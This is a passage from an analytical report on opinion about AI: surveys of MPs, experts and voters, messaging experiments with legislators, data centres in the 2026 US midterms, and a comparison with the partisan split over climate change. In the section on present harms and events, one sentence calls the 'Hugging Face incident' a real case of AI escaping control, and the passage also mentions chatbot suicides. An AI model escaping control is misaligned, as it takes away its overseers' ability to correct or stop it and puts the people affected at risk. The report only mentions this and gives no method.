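*MP survey 2023* (2023), which YouGov conducted for the AI policy network Appraise, reports that 44% of British MPs felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt that they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023) reports that the survey sampled 108 MPs, or one in six, and that 6% thought existing regulators had the skills they needed. Verdict adds that 69% lacked confidence in those regulators. The 2024 election replaced about half of the House of Commons, so these results are weak evidence of what MPs think now.

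### AI experts and voters

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked AI experts and registered voters the same questions about 18 dangers from AI, which few other researchers have done. Voters rated the dangers as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and the gap was about twice as large for damage as for likelihood. Compared with the experts, voters were especially worried about misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons, and thought existential dangers more likely.

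Experts and voters also connected the dangers differently. Experts who thought a war between great powers or the spread of authoritarian rule would be very damaging tended to say the same of catastrophes such as the collapse of civilisation. Voters' ratings of cyberattacks and of a breakdown in reliable information correlated with their ratings of a financial crash. This suggests that a message about AI misuse might lead voters to think about their savings as well as their safety, though the correlation can't show how they would react.

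Majorities of both voters and experts wanted international bodies to manage AI's risks. Although voters were more worried than experts, more of them would have left the job to technology companies (about 26%, compared with 15% of experts). Voters were also warier of national governments, and far more of them wanted AI development slowed down or paused.

The researchers leave open whether the experts were complacent or the voters alarmist. Part of the difference may come from sex and education rather than expertise. Of the 120 experts, 99 identified as male, and nearly all would have had degrees, since they had published at leading machine learning conferences. Verasight found that 57% of men and 45% of women agreed that AI would improve their daily lives, as did 59% of college graduates and 44% of people with no more than a high school education. It would be fairer to compare the experts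 with voters of the same sex and education. Comparisons between voters and politicians or their staff have the same problem, since two thirds of the senior congressional staff in the November survey were men.

To recruit the experts, the researchers emailed 8,000 people and offered a $50 gift card for ten minutes of their time, but only 1.5% took part. Strong views about AI risk could have made people either more or less willing to reply, so the direction of any bias is unclear. The results, published in 2024, are also too old to show what experts want now. Major AI companies have since called for a slowdown, which may have moved experts' views closer to the public's.

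### Which framings engage legislators

In a late 2021 experiment, an AI think tank emailed each of America's roughly 7,300 state legislators one of six randomly assigned messages, according to *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024). Some messages told a story, others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control version only introduced the think tank. Some messages were about economics and competition between countries, including China's rivalry with America, and others were about social and ethical harm, including the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software.

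These framings come from real debates. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) names the economic, geopolitical and ethical framings as the three most prominent in efforts to influence American AI policy.

The researchers counted whether each office clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar about AI. Stories raised engagement by about 30% over the control message, and expert information did equally well. This is a relative increase, so if 10% of offices responded to the control message, about 13% would have responded to a story. The economic and ethical framings worked equally well with offices of both parties.

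The design avoids the main weakness of elite surveys, because offices that ignored the email still counted in the results. The researchers also registered their plan in advance, according to *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. But a click shows interest, not agreement, and it may have come from an assistant. A framing that gets legislators' attention can also fail to win their votes. The facial recognition story engaged both Republicans and Democrats, but bills about discrimination by software split the parties in Colorado and, to a lesser extent, Illinois.

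Campaigners might learn more from which offices responded to the emails. Offices were more likely to respond in states that had not yet passed laws on AI and in legislatures with longer sessions and more staff. Schiff and Schiff point out that this is a problem, because the legislatures with the least access to information were also the hardest to reach.

The experiment can't show whether officials respond to the same framings as voters. It did not compare messages about extinction with messages about jobs or children, and it took place a year before ChatGPT was released. Legislators now receive far more messages about AI, so a single email probably has less effect.

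### Whether politicians misjudge voters

Advocates of regulation sometimes suggest that politicians would act if they knew how many voters wanted stricter rules. That could be true only if politicians underestimate public support, and there is little direct evidence on whether they do.

The closest figures come from lobbyists. In March 2026, only 4% of the lobbyists and policy leaders Punchbowl surveyed expected AI and data centres to be among voters' top three issues in the midterm elections, but half thought concern about the misuse of generative AI would be important to voters. These answers are compatible, because an issue can matter to voters without being one of their top three. Even a lobbyist who believed that one voter in six cared about AI above everything else would still have had good reason to leave it out of the top three.

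Politicians misjudge voters on other subjects. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023) surveyed 534 state legislators, who overestimated how hostile and undemocratic the other party's voters were. Giving them accurate figures reduced their own support for undemocratic practices. If legislators are equally wrong about voters' views on AI, showing them polls could change some minds. But people may have stronger reasons to exaggerate their opponents' faults than to misjudge public opinion on safety testing.

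Politicians could also go wrong by relying on polls of all adults, which would understate support for oversight among voters and especially, as Verasight found, among primary voters.

A senator could know that 71% of likely voters support compulsory safety tests and still ignore them because he expects almost none of them to vote on the issue. To find out whether the main obstacle is that legislators don't know how much support there is or that they don't expect it to affect votes, researchers would need to ask them how many of their constituents support such a law and how many would vote against someone who opposed it.

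## How high voters rank AI, and AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Backing a popular law gains a candidate little if few people vote on it. For the AI Policy Institute's safety-testing bill, which 71% of likely voters supported and 13% opposed, the gain as a share of the electorate is roughly

$$\text{net gain} = s\,v_s - o\,v_o$$

where *s* and *o* are the shares who support and oppose it, and *v* is the fraction of each group that would change their vote over it. If 1% of each group would do so, the candidate gains 0.58% of the electorate, or about 1,700 people in a House race with 300,000 voters. If the opponents care more, and 5% of them would change their vote, the gain falls to about 180 people, even though supporters still outnumber opponents by more than five to one.

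### Few voters put AI first

In The Argument's poll of early June 2026, 6% of registered voters listed AI as one of their two top issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but did not rank it as an important issue. Since 27% thought extinction likely, about 2% held that belief and also put AI in their top two. They make up about 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so the true difference could be larger or zero, but believing extinction is likely seems to do little to make voters rank AI higher.

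Two polls from October found similarly low rankings. In an NBC News poll, 3% said AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). When the polling firm TrueDot asked 1,952 registered voters about the most important issue in their vote, 3% chose data centres, which ranked 14th of 15 issues. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and might have welcomed a low figure, but NBC's result suggests the low ranking was real.

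These polls don't show whether AI rose in the ranking after the Hugging Face incident in July, because voters could name two issues in June but only one in October, and the October questions were about data centres rather than AI as a whole. The polls would probably still have shown a large rise, but they could easily have missed a small one.

### Rating an issue and ranking it

Exit polls on 3 November gave a very different impression. In NBC's poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Most of the figures below come from *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), an analysis by Alex Lundry, who built a tracker of local votes on data centres.

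| Poll | What voters were saying | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October | AI data centres are the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | Data centres are the most important issue in my vote | 3% |
| AP Voter Poll, November | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
| NBC exit poll, November | AI and data centres were a crucial factor | 23% |
| NBC exit poll, November | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |

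The low figures come from questions where people had to choose one issue, and the high ones from questions where they could call every issue crucial. In the NBC exit poll, 90% said government corruption was a crucial or major factor and 89% said the cost of living was. The war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%) also came well ahead of AI and data centres. Lobbyists correctly predicted to Punchbowl News in March that AI would not be among voters' top three issues.

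TrueDot also tested the wording with a randomised experiment. It asked half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the follow-up question only to people who said yes. In that half, 33% reported any influence. With about 976 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference is about four points, so chance can't explain the 24-point gap. Apparently, many people will say an issue influenced their vote when the question assumes that it did.

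Even fewer people might name AI if they had no list of issues to choose from. The exit polls also combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about her electricity bill counts the same as one afraid of losing control of AI.

One pre-election survey asked about advanced AI separately. At the end of September, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. These figures don't show that anyone planned to vote on such fears, though the article suggests the fears could sway the midterms. To vote on them, people would have needed to know that the candidates disagreed about superintelligence, and they could have learned this from very little of the advertising.

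### What the advertisements said

Between 2020 and 2024, Democrats and their allies ran only two ads that mentioned Big Tech, according to Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026), from a group that campaigns against the large technology companies. In 2026 it counted Democratic ads about the industry or AI in 136 races for Congress and governor. Estimates of the money involved vary enormously, mainly because each counts something different:

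| Source | What it counted | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) | Broadcast ads with data centres among their main issues, to late August | $7.6 million |
| MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) | Ads for Congress and governor that mentioned data centres, January to August | Over $45 million |
| Tech Oversight Project | Ads on tech accountability and AI, whole campaign | About $60 million |
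| Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) | Democratic-aligned ads against data centres, whole campaign | $140 million |

AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, ranked data centres 43rd of 78 issues, with 0.25% of the spending it had sorted by issue. But the number of ads was growing quickly. An NPR analysis carried by MPR News found a handful of mentions in January and about 164 in August.

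Most of these ads were about money. Democrats and Republicans both blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and many ads attacked tax breaks for the companies that build them. In Wisconsin, a group supporting David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor, promised that he would stop data centres from making bills "skyrocket", while his Republican opponent's ad called him "Data center David Crowley". A group supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, spent over $2.5 million on an ad in which he promised to protect families from data centres that raise utility rates. WYSU (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI executives and investors, had given money to a committee supporting Donalds.

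Some Democratic ads were about children and the dangers of AI, or about the use of AI to deny health coverage. Job losses ranked first in the Seismic Foundation's message test but are not among the themes the Tech Oversight Project identifies. Campaigners used the extinction framing outside political ads. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who normally make online videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on warning their audiences about rogue AI.

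Two networks of super PACs that fought over AI regulation often left AI out of their ads. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants lighter rules, and Public First wants stricter ones. Public First's affiliated non-profit received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic. ArcaMax (2026) calls the text of the networks' ads generic and quotes one that praised an Oregon congresswoman for "standing up to big pharma". Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement, and another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

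### What advertising choices reveal

The Tech Oversight Project argues that campaigns poll and test a message before spending heavily on it, so 130 of them would not have run these ads unless the tests had gone well. Two comments from party officials support part of this argument. A Republican operative told NPR that the most popular answer the party had seen was to allow data centres "as long as they pay for their own energy". The Democratic Governors Association said it included the subject in its ads because of concern about costs.

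The ads are therefore reasonable evidence that the message did well in private tests, but those tests, like the public ones, may favour attacks that voters already agreed with. Campaigns also share consultants and copy each other, so the 130 decisions are not independent evidence. Some candidates were also easier to attack on this subject. Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, for example, had championed data centres as the state's lieutenant governor.

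There is also some evidence that the message did badly. Reason reports that operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* just before the election that attacks on data centres were performing poorly, and that Democrats who led with the subject in their ads tended to do worse than other Democrats. Reason suggests that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. The Wisconsin ads fit that explanation. Alternatively, Democrats in harder races may have run more attack ads of every kind. Either explanation would make the ads look less effective than they were.

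Both super PAC networks often ran ads about subjects other than AI, even though they could have used those ads to argue their positions on AI to the public. The networks may have found that AI changed few votes, or they may have cared only about electing candidates who would be grateful for their support.

### Votes on data centres alone

Lundry tracked 47 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states on election day. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. A local ballot measure covers one subject, so even a weak preference counts in full. In a race for Congress, by contrast, a voter who dislikes data centres but cares more about abortion or grocery prices has to choose between candidates who differ on all of these.

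Support for restrictions depended on the kind of measure:

| Measure | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to have data centres | 81% |
| Votes on a particular project | 79% |
| Moratoriums and pauses | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 71% |
| Rules on process that never mention data centres | 51% |

These were different towns, so the wording alone may not explain the differences. The places that held votes are also unusual, because many had a data centre planned nearby and enough opponents to get a measure on the ballot. But the votes had real consequences, so they are much better evidence of what people will do than survey answers. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four decisions to rezone land for data centres, even though the deal behind them had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

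### Whether AI decided any race

Democrats won control of Congress, and the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had opposed data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Ohio's Senate race is perhaps the most plausible case in which data centres decided an election. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat, spent heavily on ads calling his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won by about five points. CBS News' exit poll (2026) found that voters who opposed a data centre in their community favoured Brown.

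Reversing a five-point result would have required 2.5% of voters to switch sides. Only 3% nationally named data centres as their most important issue in October, and many of them must have been Democrats already. The share was probably higher in Ohio, which held 21 of the 47 local votes, and an issue can change someone's vote without being their top issue. So data centres could have decided the race. But Brown also led heavily among voters who thought the economy was bad, and Democrats did well in states where data centres were a less prominent issue.

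In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews unseated Senator Darline Graham after running ads against "Data Center Darline". Those ads also presented Graham as a puppet of the president who neglected the cost of living, so nobody can separate the effect of the nickname from that of the other attacks. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) cites a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district as another race where data centers may have made the difference.

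The defeats of candidates with AI money behind them are weaker evidence than they look. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, lists spending by AI groups in several competitive races:

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
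| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Won the primary, lost the election |

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Public First had itself backed Marques. Every losing candidate in this table was a Republican, and Republicans lost almost everywhere that year, which explains the results better than the backers' views on AI do.

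Newsweek's finding about defeated incumbents has a similar flaw. It rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost as AI "boosters", but gave no comparable figure for the Republicans who won. If most of the winners were boosters too, the finding means little.

Primaries avoid the effect of party, but only one had become a clear contest over AI by late June. Fortune (2026) reports that the two camps had fought each other only in the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, who wanted stricter AI rules, lost. Both networks otherwise did very well in primaries. An article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office reports that Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of 28, with two still to come, and that Public First's had won every race but Bores's. Both networks probably backed mostly candidates who were going to win anyway, since they can't both have persuaded the public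 of opposite views on AI.

### Present harms or events

The backlash against data centres is the best evidence that focusing on present harms can make an AI-related issue important in elections. Electricity bills connected AI to the cost of living, which was already near the top of voters' concerns. In TrueDot's survey, 23% chose higher bills as their main worry about data centres, while 15% chose harms from AI itself. Opposition grew quickly without any catastrophe. It rose from 49% in an Annenberg poll early in 2026 to 61% that summer, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

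However, voters who are worried about household bills may not push for AI safety laws. RealClearPolitics' *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise* reports an Echelon Insights poll in which 52% thought local governments should ban data centres. Support for a ban fell to 34% when respondents were asked to suppose that the centres would fund schools, property tax cuts and water projects. Companies could therefore calm many opponents by paying more in tax, without making their AI systems safer.

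One argument for the importance of events is that AI's dangers still seem theoretical to most people. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls had long shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worries that only a crisis will make voters care about AI. The rise in Google searches after the chatbot suicides also fits this view. Yet the Hugging Face incident was a real example of AI escaping control, and three months later few voters ranked anything related to AI first. Perhaps an event changes how people vote only if it affects their own lives, as the abortion ruling did.

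A plan to build a data centre next to a housing estate is both an event and a present harm, so data centres can't settle whether events or framing makes voters rank AI higher. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking voters every month to name their most important issue in their own words, in towns with and without a planned data centre, and recording which ads had aired in each town. If mentions of AI rose mainly where the ads had aired, that would favour framing. If they rose wherever a company had announced a project, with or without ads, events would be the better explanation.

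## How American opinion on climate change divided by party

Candidates of both parties attacked data centres in 2026, but such agreement doesn't always last. In 1997 Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to think that global warming had begun. In *A Cooling Climate for Change*, Guber (2013) found that by 2010 the environment divided them more than any other political subject in Gallup's surveys, including health care and illegal immigration. This change is an example of partisan sorting, a lasting shift in which people's views on an issue come to match their party's. Climate change is a useful comparison for other issues because pollsters recorded most of the shift.

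### Three decades of Gallup polls

Gallup has asked since 1997 when the effects of global warming will begin. The table shows the share who said they already had. The figures up to 2008 come from Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, and those for March 2026 from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
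|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| 2001 | 54% | 61% | 49% | 12 points |
| 2008 | 61% | 76% | 42% | 34 points |
| 2026 | 61% | 82% | 28% | 54 points |

Dunlap's *Climate-Change Views* gives slightly different figures for 1997 (46% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans), but the gap is too small to distinguish from zero in either version. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people each time, so chance could also explain the gap's growth between 1997 and 2001, but not its growth by 2008.

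Until 2008 the gap grew mainly because Democrats became more convinced. Their share rose by 24 points, while the Republican share fell by six. Since then the Republican share has moved more, falling by 14 points while the Democratic share rose by six. During the first decade, campaigners could easily have seen the growing party divide as progress, because belief was rising nationally and few Republicans seemed to be turning against them.

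Republicans came to distrust news coverage of global warming several years before the parties were far apart on whether warming had begun. In another Gallup question, the share of Republicans who thought the news exaggerated the seriousness of global warming rose from 37% in 1997 to 59% in 2004, while the share of Democrats fell from 27% to 21%. The parties were therefore 38 points apart on news coverage in 2004, but only 15 points apart on whether warming had begun.

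The gap between the parties grew unevenly. It was 41 points in 2010, 25 in 2012 and 41 again in 2015, so the first two figures alone would have suggested that the parties were converging.

### The Kyoto debate of 1997

Committed partisans may have begun to divide over climate change within a few months of October 1997, when President Bill Clinton's administration began a campaign for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. For *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) surveyed 688 adults just before the campaign and another 725 just after the debate it set off. In between, the main television networks ran 224 stories on global warming, up from 12 in the previous three months.

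Overall opinion hardly moved. Before the debate, 77% thought the world's temperature had probably been rising, and 79% thought so afterwards. Strong supporters of the two parties moved apart:

| View | Strong Democrats, before and after | Strong Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures have been rising | 73%, 87% | 68%, 69% | 5, 18 points |
| Temperatures will rise in future | 75%, 77% | 66%, 55% | 9, 22 points |
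| Government should limit air pollution by businesses | 88%, 94% | 84%, 80% | 4, 14 points |

If each survey included about 100 strong supporters of each party, the margin of error on a change in the gap would be about 17 points. Chance could therefore explain the change in any one of these rows, but it is less likely to explain all three. The gap on a fourth question, about foreign aid, also moved in the same direction.

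Gallup interviews different people each year, so the gap between the parties in its polls could widen without anyone changing their mind about the climate, if sceptical Democrats became Republicans and worried Republicans became Democrats. The shifts of 1997 are better evidence that people changed their views, because they happened within a few months and few people change party that quickly.

### Leaders, money and remedies

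The most common explanation is that people followed elite cues, positions that a party's leaders or media take and its supporters then adopt. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes these cues as shortcuts that people are especially likely to use on subjects as technical as climate science. The cues came from Clinton and his vice president, Al Gore, on one side and from Republican leaders and conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh on the other. Congress had divided before the public did. Republicans there had voted somewhat less often for environmental protection since at least 1970, and Dunlap dates the first noticeable gap to the Republican takeover of the House in 1994.

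A second explanation is organised opposition. The American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* describes corporations and conservatives spending large sums to spread doubt. McCright and Dunlap argue in *Defeating Kyoto* that the conservative movement, which mobilised against climate policy between 1990 and 1997, was a major reason the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

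The timing suggests that money alone did not divide the public. The campaign had been running for years when Gallup found almost no partisan gap in 1997. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) reports that many fossil fuel companies, though not ExxonMobil, stopped attacking climate science after Kyoto. The gap still kept growing. But the money may have had a slow effect, by supplying arguments and sceptical scientists to the politicians and broadcasters who later gave the cues.

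The third explanation is that conservatives disliked the remedies. Cutting emissions meant regulating business and joining a binding treaty, which many conservatives saw as a threat to economic growth and national sovereignty. UCSB Geography's *American Opinions about the Cause of Climate Change* cites experiments in which people rejected evidence of a problem when they objected to its possible solutions.

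The theory that Republicans doubted climate change because they disliked the proposed remedies explains why they became the sceptical party better than it explains when. Conservatives were already wary of regulation in 1997, yet 84% of strong Republicans wanted the government to limit air pollution by businesses. The theory also fits recent polling poorly. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports that 54% of Republicans support American participation in international climate efforts, but only 21% think human activity is the main cause of warming. If dislike of the remedy caused the disbelief, fewer Republicans should support the remedy than accept the human cause. However, "international efforts" is vague, and a treaty with stated costs would probably get less support.

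### Democratic advocates or Republican sceptics

Two studies test the effect of cues more directly, and each emphasises a different party's leaders.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared conservatives' doubts about climate change with their doubts about evolution, another subject on which many of them reject the scientific consensus. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Cues in the news would produce that difference, whereas general distrust of science would raise doubts about both subjects. The United States was also the only country where interest in politics predicted both more doubt about climate change among conservatives and more belief among liberals. In a survey experiment, Tesler found signs that Americans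 would be less sceptical if more Republicans in Congress accepted climate science.

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) put more weight on the role of Democrats. They combined nearly 200 polls with an automated analysis of news coverage and found that scepticism, including among Republicans, was associated with cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. They also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans to test whether the cues caused scepticism. They conclude that Republicans reacted against a position because Democrats had taken it.

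The news coverage of 1997 fits this account. In Krosnick and colleagues' figures for October to December, stories in which someone asserted that warming was real outnumbered those in which someone denied it by about five to one. Republicans who relied on newspapers and television would have heard far more from advocates than from sceptics. But the count left out talk radio and paid advertisements, where Limbaugh and business groups made their case. Backlash also can't explain why strong Democrats became more convinced that temperatures had been rising.

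Sceptics spoke first. President George H. W. Bush's administration opposed a climate treaty in 1989, and conservative think tanks mobilised soon afterwards, but the public did not visibly divide until leading Democrats campaigned on the issue in 1997. Which side spoke first seems to have mattered less than when voters could hear their own party's leaders disagreeing with the other's.

The 2008 election offers a rough test. Both John McCain, the Republican candidate, and Barack Obama accepted climate science. Science News' *(Political) party animals* reports that Dunlap and McCright thought a McCain victory might offer the best chance of winning over sceptics, and the article warned that Republicans might harden their opposition if Obama won and proposed costly policies. Obama won, and the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun fell from 42% to 29% in two years. The recession may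 have contributed, since the Democratic share also fell, by six points. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement whose wealthy backers turned it against climate legislation, may have contributed too.

### From informed voters to the rest

More information did not bring the parties together. Guber found that people sorted by party only as they learned about global warming and became familiar with what their leaders thought of it. Dunlap and colleagues' figures show the same pattern in the partisan gap on whether warming had begun:

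| Group | 2001–2008 | Obama years |
|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 30 points | 45 points |
| People without a degree | 15 points | 29 points |
| Say they understand global warming very well | 39 points | 51 points |
| Do not say so | 16 points | 28 points |

People without a degree were about as divided by party under Obama as graduates had been in the previous period, which suggests they lagged graduates by roughly eight years.

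However, Guber notes that the cues of 1997 had the most effect on people who knew little about global warming. Perhaps they are easier to influence once a cue reaches them, but most cues reach attentive people first.

### From policy to facts, and then to solar power

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about environmental policy before they disagreed about the facts. From the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, Democrats were typically about ten percentage points more likely than Republicans to want more spending on environmental protection, according to Dunlap. Guber cites research from 1998 in which liberals and conservatives worried equally about environmental problems but disagreed about policy. Over the next decade the disagreement spread to whether warming had begun, what caused it and whether scientists agreed about it. It is less clear whether the split over climate policy came before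 the split over climate facts, because both gaps widened in the autumn of 1997.

The gaps on facts then persisted through every change of president. In seven surveys since 2016, Kennedy and Pula report a gap of at least 46 points on whether humans are the main cause of warming. The gap is now 54 points. Other measures depend more on who is in office. The share of Democrats who thought the federal government was doing too little about climate change rose from 80% in 2023, under Joe Biden, to 87% in 2026, under Donald Trump. Norman (2017) found in *Democrats Drive Rise in Concern About Global Warming* that the share of Democrats who worried a great deal about global warming rose nine points around Trump's first election, to 66%, compared with 18% of Republicans.

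Renewable energy remained common ground for much longer. In 2020, 65% of Republicans thought the country should put renewables ahead of fossil fuels. By March 2026, 28% did, compared with 83% of Democrats (Pew Research Center, 2026). The parties are now about as far apart on this as on the cause of warming. Republicans have been more supportive of solar power when they did not have to choose between it and fossil fuels. Spencer reports in *Most Americans support expanding solar and wind energy* that 73% of them favoured more solar power in 2021, down from 84% a year earlier.

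Some agreement between the parties remains on local pollution and among young people. In 2026, 48% of Republicans thought the government was doing too little to protect water quality, while 31% thought it was doing too little about climate change. The climate figure was 48% among Republicans under 30 and 21% among those aged 50 and over.

### Attempts to reverse the split

Since the early 2000s, campaigners have tried to win back conservatives by framing climate change in new ways, for example as a matter of national security or economic opportunity. Dunlap and colleagues reviewed dozens of studies in 2016 and found that these framings had modest effects at best. They knew of only one study that also showed people a message denying climate change, as real media often do. The denial message lowered belief in climate change, and the more positive framings had no effect. In some other studies,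 attempts at persuasion made Republicans less concerned.

Experiencing extreme weather has not changed opinion much more than messages have. Studies have found small effects in both directions or none. Gallup found that worry about climate change rose by at least five points in each of three years when most Americans reported an unusually warm winter, but the gap between the parties remained. Most of this evidence comes from after the parties split, so the same messages and events might have had more effect earlier, when opinion was less fixed.

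### Signs of the same process

The climate record suggests six signs that another issue is dividing in the same way.

| Sign | When it appeared on climate change | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Party leaders publicly take opposing sides | Between 1988, when the issue first got wide attention, and 1997 | About nine years |
| Strong partisans move apart | Autumn 1997 | A few months |
| One party comes to distrust the news coverage | 1997 to 2004 | About seven years |
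| The parties disagree about basic facts, with informed voters furthest apart | 1997 to 2008 | About eleven years |
| Less informed voters follow | By the Obama years | About eight years behind informed voters |
| The gap survives changes of president, and related policies lose support in one party | Since 2009, with renewable energy dividing after 2020 | Six years for renewable energy |

The dates are approximate, and several steps overlapped. Another issue could go through these steps faster, since Americans now have more partisan news sources than in 1997 and are used to dividing by party on new subjects. The steps would barely show in national averages, which hardly moved during the Kyoto debate and were the same in 2026 as in 2008. To see most of these signs, pollsters need to repeat the same question and report the answers by party and by how closely people follow the subject.

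## Whether AI opinion is dividing by party

Before 2025, Republicans worried about AI more than Democrats did. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* puts the Republican lead in concern at about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023. In June 2025 the parties were level, with 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans more concerned than excited. By September 2026 Democrats were more worried by over 20 points, though that figure comes from other pollsters, who asked different questions. The partisan gap on climate change, by contrast, started near zero and grew unevenly in one direction.

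How divided the parties look depends on what a poll asks about. Questions about worry over AI, support for rules, trust in AI companies and approval of President Trump's handling of AI have produced very different partisan gaps, sometimes in the same poll.

### Worry about AI

Pew found Democrats and Republicans about equally concerned about AI in 2025 because Democrats' concern had risen, from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while Republicans' had fallen, from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. The national figures don't show these shifts. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives 52% for all adults in 2023, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

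Other polls found little difference between the parties until the summer of 2026. WIOD's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023) reports a YouGov poll in which about three quarters of each party thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue". At the end of May 2026, YouGov (2026) still found that large majorities of both parties thought AI was advancing too quickly. The parties differed more in YouGov's poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

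| Date | Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | More worried party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 31% | About 46% | Republicans, by about 15 |
| 2023 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 46% | 59% | Republicans, by 13 |
| August 2023 | YouGov, reported by WIOD | AI could threaten human existence | 75% | 78% | Republicans, by 3 |
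| June 2025 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | Democrats, by 1 |
| October 2025 | Eom and colleagues | AI is highly risky for society | 49% | 47% | Democrats, by 2 |
| May–June 2026 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | Democrats, by 5 |
| September 2026 | YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | Democrats, by 24 |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Democrats, by 22 |

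Only the Pew rows repeat a question, so the table is not proof that a gap opened in the summer of 2026. The two questions about speed are the closest match. Their national results were nearly identical (65% and 64%), but the gap between the parties was 17 points wider in the second. If each poll had about 500 supporters of each party, the margin of error on that change would be about eight points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the change, but the pollsters used different panels and may have defined party supporters differently.

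When YouGov repeated its question about extinction, concern had risen among liberals but not among conservatives, which supports the idea that the gap between the parties has really widened. Ideology is not the same as party, but few liberals are Republicans.

Axios (2026) suggests that age explains part of the shift, because young people lean left and worry about entry-level jobs. The effect is probably small. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 57% of adults aged 18 to 25 thought AI was highly risky for society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. If the share of people aged 18 to 25 were ten percentage points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and the share aged 65 and over were ten points lower, the party gap from age would be only about 1.3 points.

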